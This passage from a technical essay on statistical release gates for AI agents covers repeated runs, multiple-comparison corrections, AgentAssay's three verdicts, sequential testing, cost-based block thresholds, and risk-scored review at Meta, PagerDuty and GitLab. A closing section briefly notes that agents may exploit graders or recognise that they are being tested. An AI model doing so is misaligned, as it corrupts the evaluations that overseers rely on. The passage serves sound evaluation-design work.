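*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to repeated runs, counting each task once however many times it is run. In a single run, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks. Its lead on one task was 0.300, which adds 0.060 to a plain five-task average, more than the overall lead. The author then ran each configuration three times and combined each task's three results into one score, which left five paired observations. Treating the results as fifteen observations would have made the comparison look more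 certain than it was.

Repeated runs still help identify unstable cases. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The agent's overall quality index varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the combinations passed their formal checks in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

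The shop should first write more refusal cases, because 30 are too few to support any general claim about improper refunds. It can then use its extra runs on the cases that pass on some runs and fail on others.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When runs are repeated, success can mean passing at least once or passing every time. In *AgentLens*, the agent passed at least once on 31 of 32 combinations, or 97%, but passed every time on only 15, or 47%. If a case has pass rate p and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of k successes is pᵏ. With a pass rate of 90% and five runs, these chances are over 99.9% and 59%, respectively.

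An average pass rate doesn't determine either figure for a whole suite. An agent that always passes nine cases and always fails the tenth averages 90%, and so does one that passes each of the ten cases 90% of the time. The first agent passes 90% of the cases every time, however many runs there are. Over five runs, the second passes 59% of the cases every time, on average.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate business software. On an expense reimbursement task, an Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80 over three runs, but Qwen could not reproduce its best result. A Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the variation to long workflows, in which an early mistake affects every later step. Tasks that cross several applications contain more such mistakes and vary most. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* also found that the amount of disagreement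 between repeated runs depended on the task. Even with five runs per configuration, its intervals around average scores were wide.

The right measure for a gate depends on what happens after a failure. If a coding agent makes five attempts and a reliable test picks out the one that works, succeeding once is enough. But a customer of the shop can keep repeating an improper claim until the agent accepts it. If the agent refuses such a claim 95% of the time, and each new conversation is an independent attempt, a customer who tries up to ten times has about a 40% chance of being paid.

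Requiring success every time makes false blocks much more common, though. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 74% chance of passing all 30 refusal cases if the shop runs each case once, but only a 22% chance if the shop runs each case five times. The shop would do better to set a maximum failure rate and collect enough runs to test it.

### Many checks at once

If a gate blocks a change whenever any check shows a significant loss, false alarms accumulate with the number of checks. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, stop 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless changes. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of checks. Each check is then less likely to catch a real regression, so the gate needs more runs to compensate.

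If the gate ships only when every check shows non-inferiority, each added check makes it more likely that a good change will be blocked. Ten independent tests with 90% power all pass only 0.90¹⁰, or 35%, of the time, even when the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline. Dividing the 5% significance level by ten would make this worse. Each test needs more power, and therefore more runs.

Mårten Schultzberg, Sebastian Ankargren and Mattias Frånberg of Spotify work out both corrections in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. Their rule for shipping a product change sorts the metrics by purpose:

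| Kind of metric | Condition for shipping | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one is significantly better | Minutes of music played |
| Guardrail | Every one is shown to be no worse than its margin | Minutes of podcasts played |
| Deterioration | None is significantly worse | Share of users with a crash |
| Quality | No test finds a fault in the experiment itself | Users split between the groups in the intended proportion |

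All success and guardrail metrics also count as deterioration metrics, so even a loss within a guardrail's margin can stop a release.

Let α be the permitted chance of wrongly shipping a change and β the permitted chance of wrongly holding back a good one. Any one of the S success metrics can satisfy the first condition, so each is tested at a significance level of α/S. Each guardrail can be tested at the full α because a change must pass every guardrail test to ship. If a change harms one guardrail by its full margin, its chance of passing that guardrail's test is at most α, however many other tests there are.

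Power works the other way round. With G guardrails, there are G + 1 conditions that a good change could fail by bad luck, so each test needs power of at least 1 − β/(G + 1). Deterioration and quality tests add further chances of a false alarm. If those tests together have a false-alarm rate of at most α₋, the permitted miss rate for each success or guardrail test becomes

β* = (β − α₋) / [(1 − α₋)(G + 1)]

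(The paper's proposition has α here, but its proof uses α₋.) With five guardrails, an overall power of 80% and an α₋ of 5%, each test needs a power of about 97.4%. A guardrail test needs roughly twice as much data to reach that power as it does to reach 80%.

Schultzberg and his colleagues simulated the rule 100,000 times in each of several settings, with five success metrics, five guardrails, two further deterioration metrics and two quality tests. When the metrics were independent and the change was good on all of them, the uncorrected rule shipped it 25.5% of the time. Correcting only for false alarms raised that to 32.3%, and the full method raised it to 85.9%. When nothing had changed, the full method shipped between 1% and 5% of the time, depending on how the metrics were correlated. The uncorrected rule shipped as much as 11.3% of the time in one setting.

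The shop could make routine questions its success metric and treat valid refunds and refusals as guardrails. For an overall power of 90%, each of the three tests then needs a power of about 96.7%. At a five-point margin, the refusal test would need about 310 runs of each version instead of about 220, before any allowance for deterioration tests. A quality test could check that both versions ran on the same cases and lost about the same number to crashes.

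### AgentAssay's three verdicts

Varun Pratap Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* (March 2026) presents a gate for agents that can report when there is too little evidence to pass or fail a version. To test a version against a threshold, the gate runs the same scenario repeatedly and computes a 95% interval for the true pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In the paper's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100, and a pass after 200.

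If the shop pools its refusal cases and applies this rule with its 95% minimum, the candidate fails, because its 24 out of 30 gives an interval from 63% to 90%. The baseline's 29 out of 30 is inconclusive. Even 30 out of 30 would be inconclusive, because the interval reaches down to 89%. A version with no failures would need 73 runs to pass.

When a gate compares two versions, the verdict is "fail" if the drop in score is significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum, such as ten points. The verdict is "pass" if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect the minimum drop with the chosen power, because a test with too few runs could miss a real drop. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

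Fisher's exact test, one of the tests the paper suggests, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.051 on the shop's 30 refusals. With so few runs, the verdict is inconclusive, and a person would have to review the results. Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as separate samples. The paired test, which accounts for both versions facing the same cases, gave 0.03.

The paper's theorem on power does not account for the effect of the double condition for a fail. When the true drop is exactly ten points, the observed drop is smaller than ten about half the time, so the gate blocks only about half of such changes, not the stated 90%. With 214 runs of each version, roughly another 40% would be inconclusive and go to a person, and 10% would pass.

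The deployment gate combines the scenarios, adjusting their p-values for the number of tests:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Every scenario passes and coverage reaches its minimum |
| Block | At least one scenario fails |
| Manual review | No scenario fails, but at least one is inconclusive or coverage is too low |

Coverage is a geometric mean of five shares, which measure how much the tests exercised the agent's tools, its decision paths, its internal states, extreme inputs to its tools and the models it is meant to support. The three decisions return exit codes 0, 1 and 2. Many pipelines treat any code other than 0 as a failure, so a team that wants a hold to be handled differently from a failure has to configure code 2 separately.

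*AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. That figure applies to comparing one version with a pass rate known in advance. If both versions are measured, at 90% and 80%, the paper's formula gives about 214 runs of each. At the paper's price of $5 to $15 for a complex run, 50 scenarios cost $25,000 to $75,000 with 100 runs each, and about $54,000 to $161,000 with 214 runs each for the candidate alone.

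For everyday use, the paper recommends at most 30 runs per scenario to detect drops of 15 percentage points. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 90% to 75% takes about 106 runs of each version. With 30 runs of each, a gate would detect this drop a little less than half the time.

### Stopping early

Many of those runs are unnecessary when the answer is clear. A team can reject a candidate that fails its first eight runs without doing the other 92. But it can't apply an ordinary significance test after every batch and stop when the result is significant, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches raises the overall false-alarm rate to about 19%.

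Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, allows a look after every run. *AgentAssay* adapts it to agents. The team chooses an acceptable pass rate, say 90%, and an unacceptable one, say 80%. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and compares how well the two rates explain the results so far:

- After a pass, it adds ln(0.80/0.90), which is −0.12.
- After a failure, it adds ln(0.20/0.10), which is +0.69.
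- If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, it stops and accepts the agent.
- If the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or +2.89, it stops and rejects the agent.
- Between the two limits, it runs the agent again.

The limits depend on the permitted error rates, here a 5% chance of rejecting an agent that passes 90% of the time and a 10% chance of accepting one that passes 80%. The test accepts an agent that passes its first 20 runs. Each failure cancels about six passes, so an agent with one failure needs 26 runs. The test rejects an agent that fails its first five runs.

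The test takes about 54 runs on average by the paper's formulas, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. A fixed test against a known rate takes roughly 100, about twice as many. (The paper prints averages of 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from its formula.) If the true rate is around 85%, the average rises to about 80 runs. Some tests will take far longer, so a gate also needs a maximum number of runs, and it should return a hold if a test reaches that maximum without crossing a limit.

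The order of the runs can also affect the verdict. If the shop's pipeline ran its 120 routine questions first, a sequential test on the pooled results could accept the candidate before it had received a single improper claim. *AgentAssay* avoids this by testing each scenario separately.

The gate's sequential test compares the candidate with fixed rates, but its algorithm then applies the two-version verdict to whatever runs the test produced. Twenty or fifty runs are too few for that verdict to have 90% power. A team that followed the algorithm literally would send most good candidates to manual review.

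### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

The evaluation used 7,605 runs on five models and three kinds of task (shopping, customer support and programming) and cost $227. These were short runs at about three cents each, far from the $5 to $15 of the cost estimate. For the main comparison, the paper repeated each method 25 times on ten pairings of model and task:

| Method | Average runs per check | Claimed saving in cost | Claimed detection rate |
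|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | none | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 77.6% | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 79.5% | 86% |
| Full system | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The sequential test took 22 runs every time because the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout. When nothing fails, the test stops as soon as the string of passes is long enough, as it did after 20 runs in the example above. The 78% saving is therefore the best case, and testing an agent that sometimes fails would save less. The experiment also introduced no regressions, so it doesn't show how often any of the methods catches a real drop in the pass rate.

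A fingerprint is 14 numbers that describe a run, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test compares the fingerprints of two sets of runs, which in principle can reveal a change that pass rates miss. But without a known regression, a detection rate of 86% (79% elsewhere in the paper) has no clear meaning, because the detections were false alarms if both sets came from the same agent. A changed fingerprint also isn't necessarily a fault. The shop's developer, for example, added her instruction to make conversations shorter.

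The full system needed no new runs because it analysed stored records of earlier ones. That works for some questions, such as whether the current agent has ever broken a rule. Under the paper's own theorem on stored records, it can't work for a new version, which has no records yet. Reusing stored baseline runs can halve a team's work, as long as the tools, data and graders haven't changed since. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions would properly test the gate, but the paper describes them as still in preparation.

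### Two ways to settle an uncertain result

*AgentAssay* sends uncertain results to a person. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe an earlier gate for ordinary machine-learning models that instead has the team choose in advance whether uncertain results pass or fail. Its conditions use three quantities: the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy, and the share of predictions on which the two differ. A team might require the new model to be more accurate by two percentage points, with a tolerance of one point.

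The system tests enough examples to keep the estimation error within the tolerance, with a probability such as 99.99%. If the measured gain is above three points, the condition is true. If it is below one point, the condition is false. In between, the result is "unknown", and the team's chosen mode settles it:

| Mode | An unknown result | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Free of false positives | Rejects the model | Accepting a model that doesn't meet the condition |
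| Free of false negatives | Accepts the model | Rejecting a model that does |

The choice of mode therefore explicitly sets the burden of proof. Renggli and colleagues suggest the first mode for requiring that each version improve on the last, and the second for a minimum standard that should catch only obviously bad models. For the condition "the loss on refusals is below five points", the first mode would make the shop's gate a non-inferiority test, and the second would make it block a change only on proof of harm.

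Measuring one model's accuracy to within one point, with 99.99% reliability, takes more than 46,000 labelled examples. Comparing 32 successive models with their predecessors at the same precision takes a test set of about 267,000, even if the developers never see the results. With a tolerance of five points, it takes about 10,700. These figures are much higher than the earlier ones partly because the accepted chance of error is only one in 10,000, and partly because they come from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variation in the results.

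Most of the savings come from how few predictions a new model changes, which is also why the paired test is efficient. If a new model changes at most 10% of the predictions, the difference in accuracy can't vary much, and about 29,000 examples are enough for the 32 models. Examples on which both models agree don't affect the difference, so nobody has to label them. Each new model then needs about 2,200 labels, or about three hours of work at five seconds a label.

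Renggli and colleagues replayed eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. The gate required each new model to improve by at least two points. The standard formula required 44,268 test examples, but the 5,509 available were enough for a tolerance of two points with 99.8% reliability, because successive models differed on no more than 10% of predictions. In both modes, the gate ended with the seventh of the eight models in place, which was consistent with the models' accuracy on the test data.

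The shop could use this idea in its grading. If code compares the final state of the customer database after each pair of runs, people need to judge only the refund cases where the two states differ. The pipeline still has to run both versions on every case, and some of the differences people review will be due to chance. This is rarely a problem with a classifier, because it normally gives the same text the same label every time.

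## How strict should a gate be?

With a fixed number of runs, a stricter gate misses fewer regressions but blocks more acceptable changes. Adding runs makes both errors rarer. The right setting depends on how serious each error is and how many of the changes that reach the gate are harmful.

### A thousand changes

Suppose a company's developers propose 1,000 agent changes, of which 50 are harmful. The company can choose between two gates. The permissive gate catches 80% of harmful changes and falsely blocks 10% of acceptable ones. The strict gate catches 95% and falsely blocks 30%. The company could also ship everything or nothing:

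| Policy | Regressions missed | Good changes stopped | Blocks that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate | 50 | 0 | none |
| Permissive gate | 10 | 95 | 70% |
| Strict gate | 2.5 | 285 | 86% |
| Block everything | 0 | 950 | 95% |

The permissive gate passes 90% of good changes, yet 70% of its blocks are wrong because the base rate, the share of all changes that are harmful, is only 5%. Out of 1,000 changes, the gate blocks 40 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 good ones. If the base rate were 1%, 93% of the same gate's blocks would be wrong. If it were 20%, a third would be. A gate can therefore be worth having even if developers are right that most of its blocks are mistaken.

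Switching to the strict gate prevents 7.5 more regressions but blocks 190 more good changes, so it is worthwhile only if a missed regression does more than about 25 times (190 / 7.5) as much harm as a false block. By the same arithmetic, the permissive gate is better than no gate once the ratio of harms reaches 2.4, and blocking everything is better than the strict gate only if the ratio exceeds 266.

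These break-even points depend on the base rate of harmful changes. If 1% of changes are harmful, the strict gate beats the permissive one only when the ratio is above 132. If 20% are harmful, the ratio only has to be above about 5. A team whose developers start proposing safer changes should therefore loosen its gate, as long as the two costs stay the same.

### When a block is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single change. Let p be the probability that the change is harmful, given everything the team knows, including the test results. Let C_miss be the cost of shipping a harmful change and C_block the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Shipping has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

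p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If missing a regression is as bad as blocking a harmless change, the gate should block changes that are more likely harmful than not. If missing a regression is 25 times as bad, the gate should block any change with more than a 3.8% chance of being harmful.

In this rule, p is the probability that the new instruction is harmful, given that all five flips went from pass to fail. It differs from the p-value of 0.06 for the shop's refusal cases, which assumes that the instruction made no difference. To calculate p, we also need the base rate of harmful changes. Suppose that 5% of the shop's changes are harmful, and that a harmful change makes nine in ten flips go from pass to fail. The probability that all five flips go that way is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the change is harmful and 0.5⁵, or 3%, if it makes no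 difference. The result is about 19 times as likely under a harmful change. The odds before the test were 19 to 1 against harm, so they are now about even, and p is about 50%.

To apply the rule, the shop also needs to know what each kind of error costs. If it receives 1,000 improper claims a month, the measured drop would mean about 39 extra wrongful refunds a week. At $50 each, a regression that goes unnoticed for a week costs roughly $2,000. If a false block costs $500 in delay and the developer's time, the gate should block when p is above 500 / 2,500, or 20%. The gate should therefore block this candidate, even though a conventional significance test at the 5% level would let it through.

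If a reviewer can settle the question for $100, holding the change costs less than either shipping or blocking it when p is between 5% and 80%. At 50%, the expected cost is $1,000 for shipping, $250 for blocking and $100 for holding. The shop should have someone investigate the five failed refusals before it decides.

### Where the rule breaks down

Few teams know their base rate. If only 1% of the shop's changes were harmful, the same five flips would give a p of 16% instead of 50%, and the gate would ship the candidate if it had no option to hold. A team can estimate the rate from past releases, but a regression that nobody noticed counts as a good change in those records, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

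The rule also minimises the average cost over many changes, which makes sense only if the company can absorb each loss. If each change has a 0.1% chance of causing a ruinous, irreversible error, the chance of at least one such error over 1,000 changes is 63%. Setting C_miss to infinity doesn't help, because the threshold becomes zero and the gate blocks everything. For such errors, a team does better to restrict what the agent can do, as the shop does with its $100 limit on refunds, or to require a person's approval for the dangerous action.

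A false block and a missed regression often affect different people. The block delays the developer, while the regression may harm customers. If the developer alone sets the threshold, she may give too much weight to the delay.

Finally, the rule treats the gate's error rates as fixed, but people change their behaviour when a gate stops them often.

### What strictness costs in practice

Google requires every test in a project to pass before developers submit code or release the project. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result, meaning the test both passed and failed on the same code. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so around 15 would fail even if the change had no fault. Almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree, and engineers were adding flakiness about as fast as they removed it.

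Of the cases where a passing test began to fail, 84% involved a flaky test. Developers commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests because so many earlier alarms had been false. Some dismissed a failure as flaky and later learned that their code had caused it. Micco compares these developers to airline pilots who ignored an alarm on the Boeing 737.

Google's remedies had drawbacks too. Developers could mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. With a 15-minute test, a real fault then took 45 minutes to discover. Another tool removed very flaky tests from the critical path, which could hide a real bug in the code under test. The three-failures rule would be worse for an agent, because an agent's faults are intermittent. If a change makes the shop's agent pay a particular improper claim half the time, the test will fail three times in a row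 only one time in eight.

A strict gate can do worse than a permissive one if developers ignore its alarms. Suppose the developers in the invented company override half of the strict gate's blocks without looking into them. The gate then stops only 24 of the 50 harmful changes and still stops 142 good ones. The permissive gate would do better on both counts if everyone obeyed it, stopping 40 harmful changes and 95 good ones. The strict gate misses more harmful changes than the permissive one once developers override more than about one in six of its blocks at random.

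Developers can also respond to a slow or strict process by combining several changes into one release. If each change has a 5% chance of being harmful, a release with ten changes has about a 40% chance of containing at least one harmful change. If the gate blocks the release, it also delays the good changes, and the team has to work out which change was at fault. A gain from one change can also hide a loss from another, just as an average can hide a failing group.

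Research on approval processes supports the concern about large batches. DORA, a software delivery research programme now owned by Google, studied organisations where a senior manager or a board outside the team approves each change. DORA's *streamlining change approval* reports that its 2019 research found no evidence linking more formal external review to fewer failed changes. Heavyweight approval slowed delivery and led to larger, less frequent releases, and the data supported the hypothesis that these carry more risk. DORA warns that organisations often respond to failures by adding more approvals, which makes delays longer and batches even larger.

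*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book from the same programme, draws a stronger conclusion. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, it says that external approval is worse than having no approval process at all. This conclusion is based on correlations. Organisations with external approval delivered more slowly and took longer to restore service, but their changes failed no less often. Correlations can't rule out that organisations with riskier systems adopt heavier approval and would have had more failures without it. The finding is also about approval by people outside the team. DORA recommends automated tests and review by colleagues, so its research is not an argument against a strict, fast automated check.

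A block also keeps the baseline in service, and the baseline may be more harmful than the candidate. The shop's current agent fails 20% of valid refund cases, while the candidate fails 14%. If customers make 1,000 valid claims a month and these rates hold, the current agent will mishandle 60 more claims than the candidate would for each month of delay. C_block should include that harm, and it can exceed C_miss when a change repairs a serious fault. If C_block is three times C_miss, the gate should block only when the probability of harm is above 75%. DORA advises making the normal process fast and reliable enough for emergency changes, so that urgent fixes don't need a separate route with weaker checks.

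### Meta's risk scores

Some companies do block all releases for short periods, called code freezes, during holidays or major events, when an outage would be especially damaging. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company that used to freeze all changes in the holiday season. The company has since moved towards assessing the risk of each change, because the freezes reduced developers' productivity.

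*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a score that Meta, the owner of Facebook, built to rank code changes by how likely they are to cause a severe incident for users. The version in use was a simple statistical model with about a dozen inputs, such as how many files the change modifies, whether those files have been involved in an earlier incident and how experienced the author is. The researchers compared it with language models that read the change itself.

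Meta varies the share of changes its gate blocks, always starting with the riskiest. The gate blocks 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to repair damage, 10% at an intermediate level, and 50% at times of heavy use such as Black Friday. This fits the cost rule, since a missed regression does more harm at those times.

To test the models, Abreu and colleagues replayed 181,052 past changes, of which 305 had caused an incident:

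| Share of changes gated | Incidents caught, simple model | Incidents caught, best language model | Changes gated per incident caught, simple model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 159 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 213 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 351 |

Random blocking would catch 5%, 10% and 50% of incidents at those respective levels, so both models do better than chance. The language model also outperformed the simple model used in a second part of the company, catching 39.4% of incidents at the 10% level compared with 26.3%.

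However, the base rate was only 0.17%, and with either model, more than 99% of the blocked changes would have been harmless at every level. The number of extra blocks per incident caught also rises steeply as the gate gets stricter. With the simple model, going from blocking 10% of changes to 50% blocks about 72,400 more changes and catches 173 more incidents, or one for every 420 extra blocks. A complete freeze would catch the last 47 incidents but block more than 1,900 additional changes for each one. A company can compare those figures with its own estimate of what an incident costs.

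"Caught" here means only that the gate would have blocked the change. Meta's freezes are temporary, so a developer whose change the gate blocks on Friday can release it on Monday. If nobody finds the fault before then, the gate has only postponed the incident, though more engineers may be at work when it happens.

The scores would also need recalibrating before they could be used as the p in the cost rule. Because incidents were so rare, the researchers rebalanced the training data to five harmless changes for every harmful one, which made the share of harmful changes a hundred times its true value. A model trained on such data can still rank changes well, but its raw scores greatly overstate the probability of harm. Blocking the riskiest 10% needs only a ranking, so the raw scores are enough for that.

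Base rates also affect how well a risk model's reported accuracy carries over to a new setting. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) presents a model for Amazon's Prime Video, which freezes all deployments during live events. On held-out data from 2024, 92.6% of the changes that the model flagged were risky, and it flagged 78.8% of the risky ones. If half the changes in that data were risky, only about 40% of the model's flags would be correct in a setting where 5% of changes are risky. It would still let through about a fifth of the risky changes during live events, when an incident does the most harm. The paper describes a planned trial during these events in which the model makes predictions without affecting releases.

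### Which changes may skip review

Meta later used its risk score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth, and that reviewers were falling behind. Meta's system, RADAR, approves the safest changes automatically and sends the rest to people.

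RADAR's strictness depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the change. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with 20% of AI-written ones. The AI limit rises to 50% for approved runbooks, which are standing instructions to Meta's coding agent for one type of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and have few reversals. The change must also pass fixed rules, such as not touching code covered by financial reporting law, and a language model must find no sign of risk in it. A good risk score can't make up for failing any of these checks.

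RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reversed at one third the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under human review too. In the 2024 replay, the half of changes that the simple model rated safer caused incidents at less than a fifth of the rate of the other half, without any new form of review. Adams and colleagues say their comparison isn't causal.

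Meta also relaxed one of RADAR's thresholds from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that 60.31% of eligible changes are now approved automatically and that safety did not get worse. They don't report the earlier approval rate, and they give incident and reversal rates only for all reviewed changes together, not separately for before and after the switch. A slight rise in incidents among the newly admitted changes could therefore have gone unnoticed.

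PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, is developing a more fine-grained policy for code written by agents. Its *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) sorts changes into ten categories of work, from documentation to database restructuring, and five tiers of impact. The tier depends on how far a change reaches and how easily someone could undo it, because a one-line change to billing can be riskier than a long change to documentation. One classifier assigns both labels from the plan before the agent writes any code, and another checks them against the finished code.

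The two labels give 50 groups. A group qualifies for automatic approval only if PagerDuty has seen enough examples and people have approved a high enough share of them without asking for revisions. Anything that no policy covers goes to a person. PagerDuty doesn't publish its thresholds, and dividing the evidence 50 ways leaves little in each group. If the company had 3,000 agent-written changes, each group would have 60 on average. Even 60 approvals in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%. That rate is acceptable only where a harmful change is less than about 20 times as bad as a false block.

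The approvals are weak evidence. PagerDuty points out that a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have studied it closely or barely looked. Early users are also likely to be enthusiasts who interpret ambiguous results favourably. Once a group starts to ship without review, it stops producing the approval data that justified the decision. PagerDuty plans to have people check a sample of automatically approved changes and to watch for reversals, corrections and incidents. As of July 2026, the system only classified changes and collected evidence, and people still made every decision to merge.

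### Setting strictness by risk

*Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends matching the level of review to a change's risk. Low-risk changes go through automated gates, while subject experts and business owners review high-risk ones, including any change that gives an agent more autonomy. AWS warns against using one process for everything, because a heavyweight board delays minor tweaks and a rubber stamp approves increases in autonomy without expert scrutiny.

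GitLab, which makes a software development platform, sorts decisions by whether it can reverse them. Under its *AI Section Product Development Flow*, a reversible decision ships with a notification to the relevant reviewers. For an irreversible one, the person responsible first assigns it to one of two tiers, and the lower-risk tier has a 48-hour review window. A mistake in a reversible decision is easier to correct, so the cost rule also calls for a looser check there.

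Strictness can also depend on how much an agent may do without permission. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* defines four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Recommend | Suggest an action |
| Prepare | Create something a person can apply, such as a proposed code change |
| Execute with approval | Act after an authorised person agrees |
| Execute within boundaries | Act alone within a set scope and refer exceptions to a person |

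GitLab recommends testing an agent at the level of autonomy a team could realistically authorise, because testing only its recommendations gives little evidence of whether it can safely make changes. It also recommends setting the criteria before a trial begins. In its example of an agent that repairs failed software builds, the repair must pass the tests, the developer must accept it, the agent must stay within its permissions, and the work must take at least 25% less effort than before. All four conditions must hold, so a 60% reduction in effort would not make up for an agent exceeding its permissions.

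Tiers based on the content of an edit work less well for changes to agents than for ordinary code. PagerDuty can assume that a change to a documentation file will affect only the documentation, but an edit meant to change only an agent's tone may also change how it handles refunds. It is safer to base the tier on the worst action the agent can take with its tools. Under that policy, every edit to the shop's agent would have to pass the refund tests as long as the agent can issue refunds. An edit to a second agent that only answers questions about opening hours could go through a permissive gate.

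### Overriding a verdict

Because every gate makes false blocks, a team needs an agreed way to override a block. During Meta's freezes, a developer whose change can't wait can request an exception by citing one of several standard reasons, and a manager decides whether to grant it. Many regulators require someone other than the author to approve a change, which DORA calls segregation of duties. By that principle, the shop's developer should not override a block on her own edit. The head of customer service might be a better choice, because they would have to deal with both the wrongful refunds and the customers waiting for better answers.

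Stopping a change usually risks less than releasing one, so more people can be allowed to stop one. RADAR waits for a set time before it releases a bot's change, and a human reviewer can reject the change during the wait. Meta can also pause automation for any use that causes safety incidents. At PagerDuty, engineering leaders will be able to withdraw an agent's permission to ship a type of work if its results are poor or if a major launch has made the company more cautious. They won't need to alter the agent, because the permission is part of a separate policy.

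DORA recommends keeping reviews, comments and approvals in the platform where developers do their work. For an agent gate, a useful record would include the exact versions of the candidate and the baseline, the failed check, its result and its threshold. It would also include who overrode the verdict and why, and a date for checking what happened afterwards. If the reason given is that the test is flaky, a rerun under a rule agreed in advance can confirm or refute it. The claim that a customer needs the change today concerns C_block and isn't evidence about whether the failure is real.

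Over time, these records help a team adjust its thresholds. Suppose the shop overrides 30 blocks from one check and none of the 30 changes turns out to be harmful. Then probably fewer than 10% of the changes this check blocks are harmful. The shop's costs justify blocking only when more than 20% are harmful, so the check looks too strict. The estimate is likely somewhat low, because people tend to override the blocks that look most like mistakes. To correct for this, the shop could have a reviewer work out whether some of the changes that stayed blocked were harmful.

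## What happens when the same gate is used again and again?

A gate's error rates describe one test of one change, but a developer whose change the gate blocks will usually revise it and try again, as a normal part of the job. Suppose a version of the shop's agent has a true refusal rate of 90% on improper claims, below the required 95%. It still has an 18% chance of passing by getting at least 29 of the 30 refusal cases right. If the developer submits five such versions, worded differently but no better, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With ten, it is 87%. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat.

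A passing score can also become misleading with repeated use if developers tailor their changes to the test, agents exploit the grader or recognise that they are being tested, or the test goes out of date.

### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Suppose the developer tries 20 wordings at once, and none of them changes the agent's true pass rate of 88.5%. If the 200 cases behave like independent draws, each score has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will score about 92.7% on average, which is higher than the 91.5% her actual candidate scored.

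Running the winner again on the same cases removes only part of the luck. A wording may happen to suit those 200 cases, and it will keep that advantage on every rerun. Detecting this requires cases that played no part in the choice. Statisticians call a set of such cases a holdout. It stops being independent once people use its results to decide what to try next.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the error from reusing a holdout can get. Its experiment used random data with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 as a holdout. The analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label best, kept only those whose correlation also appeared in the holdout, and then tested the finished classifier on the same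 holdout. The reported accuracy was over 63%.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. For each score the analyst requests, the program compares the averages on the training set and the holdout. If they differ by less than a threshold (four points in the experiment), it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It returns no more scores once the budget is used up. The program also adds noise to the threshold. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

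Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The guarantee requires far more data than a team testing agents could collect. The formula in the proof gives about 1.4 million holdout cases for answering 100 questions to within ten points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser ones.

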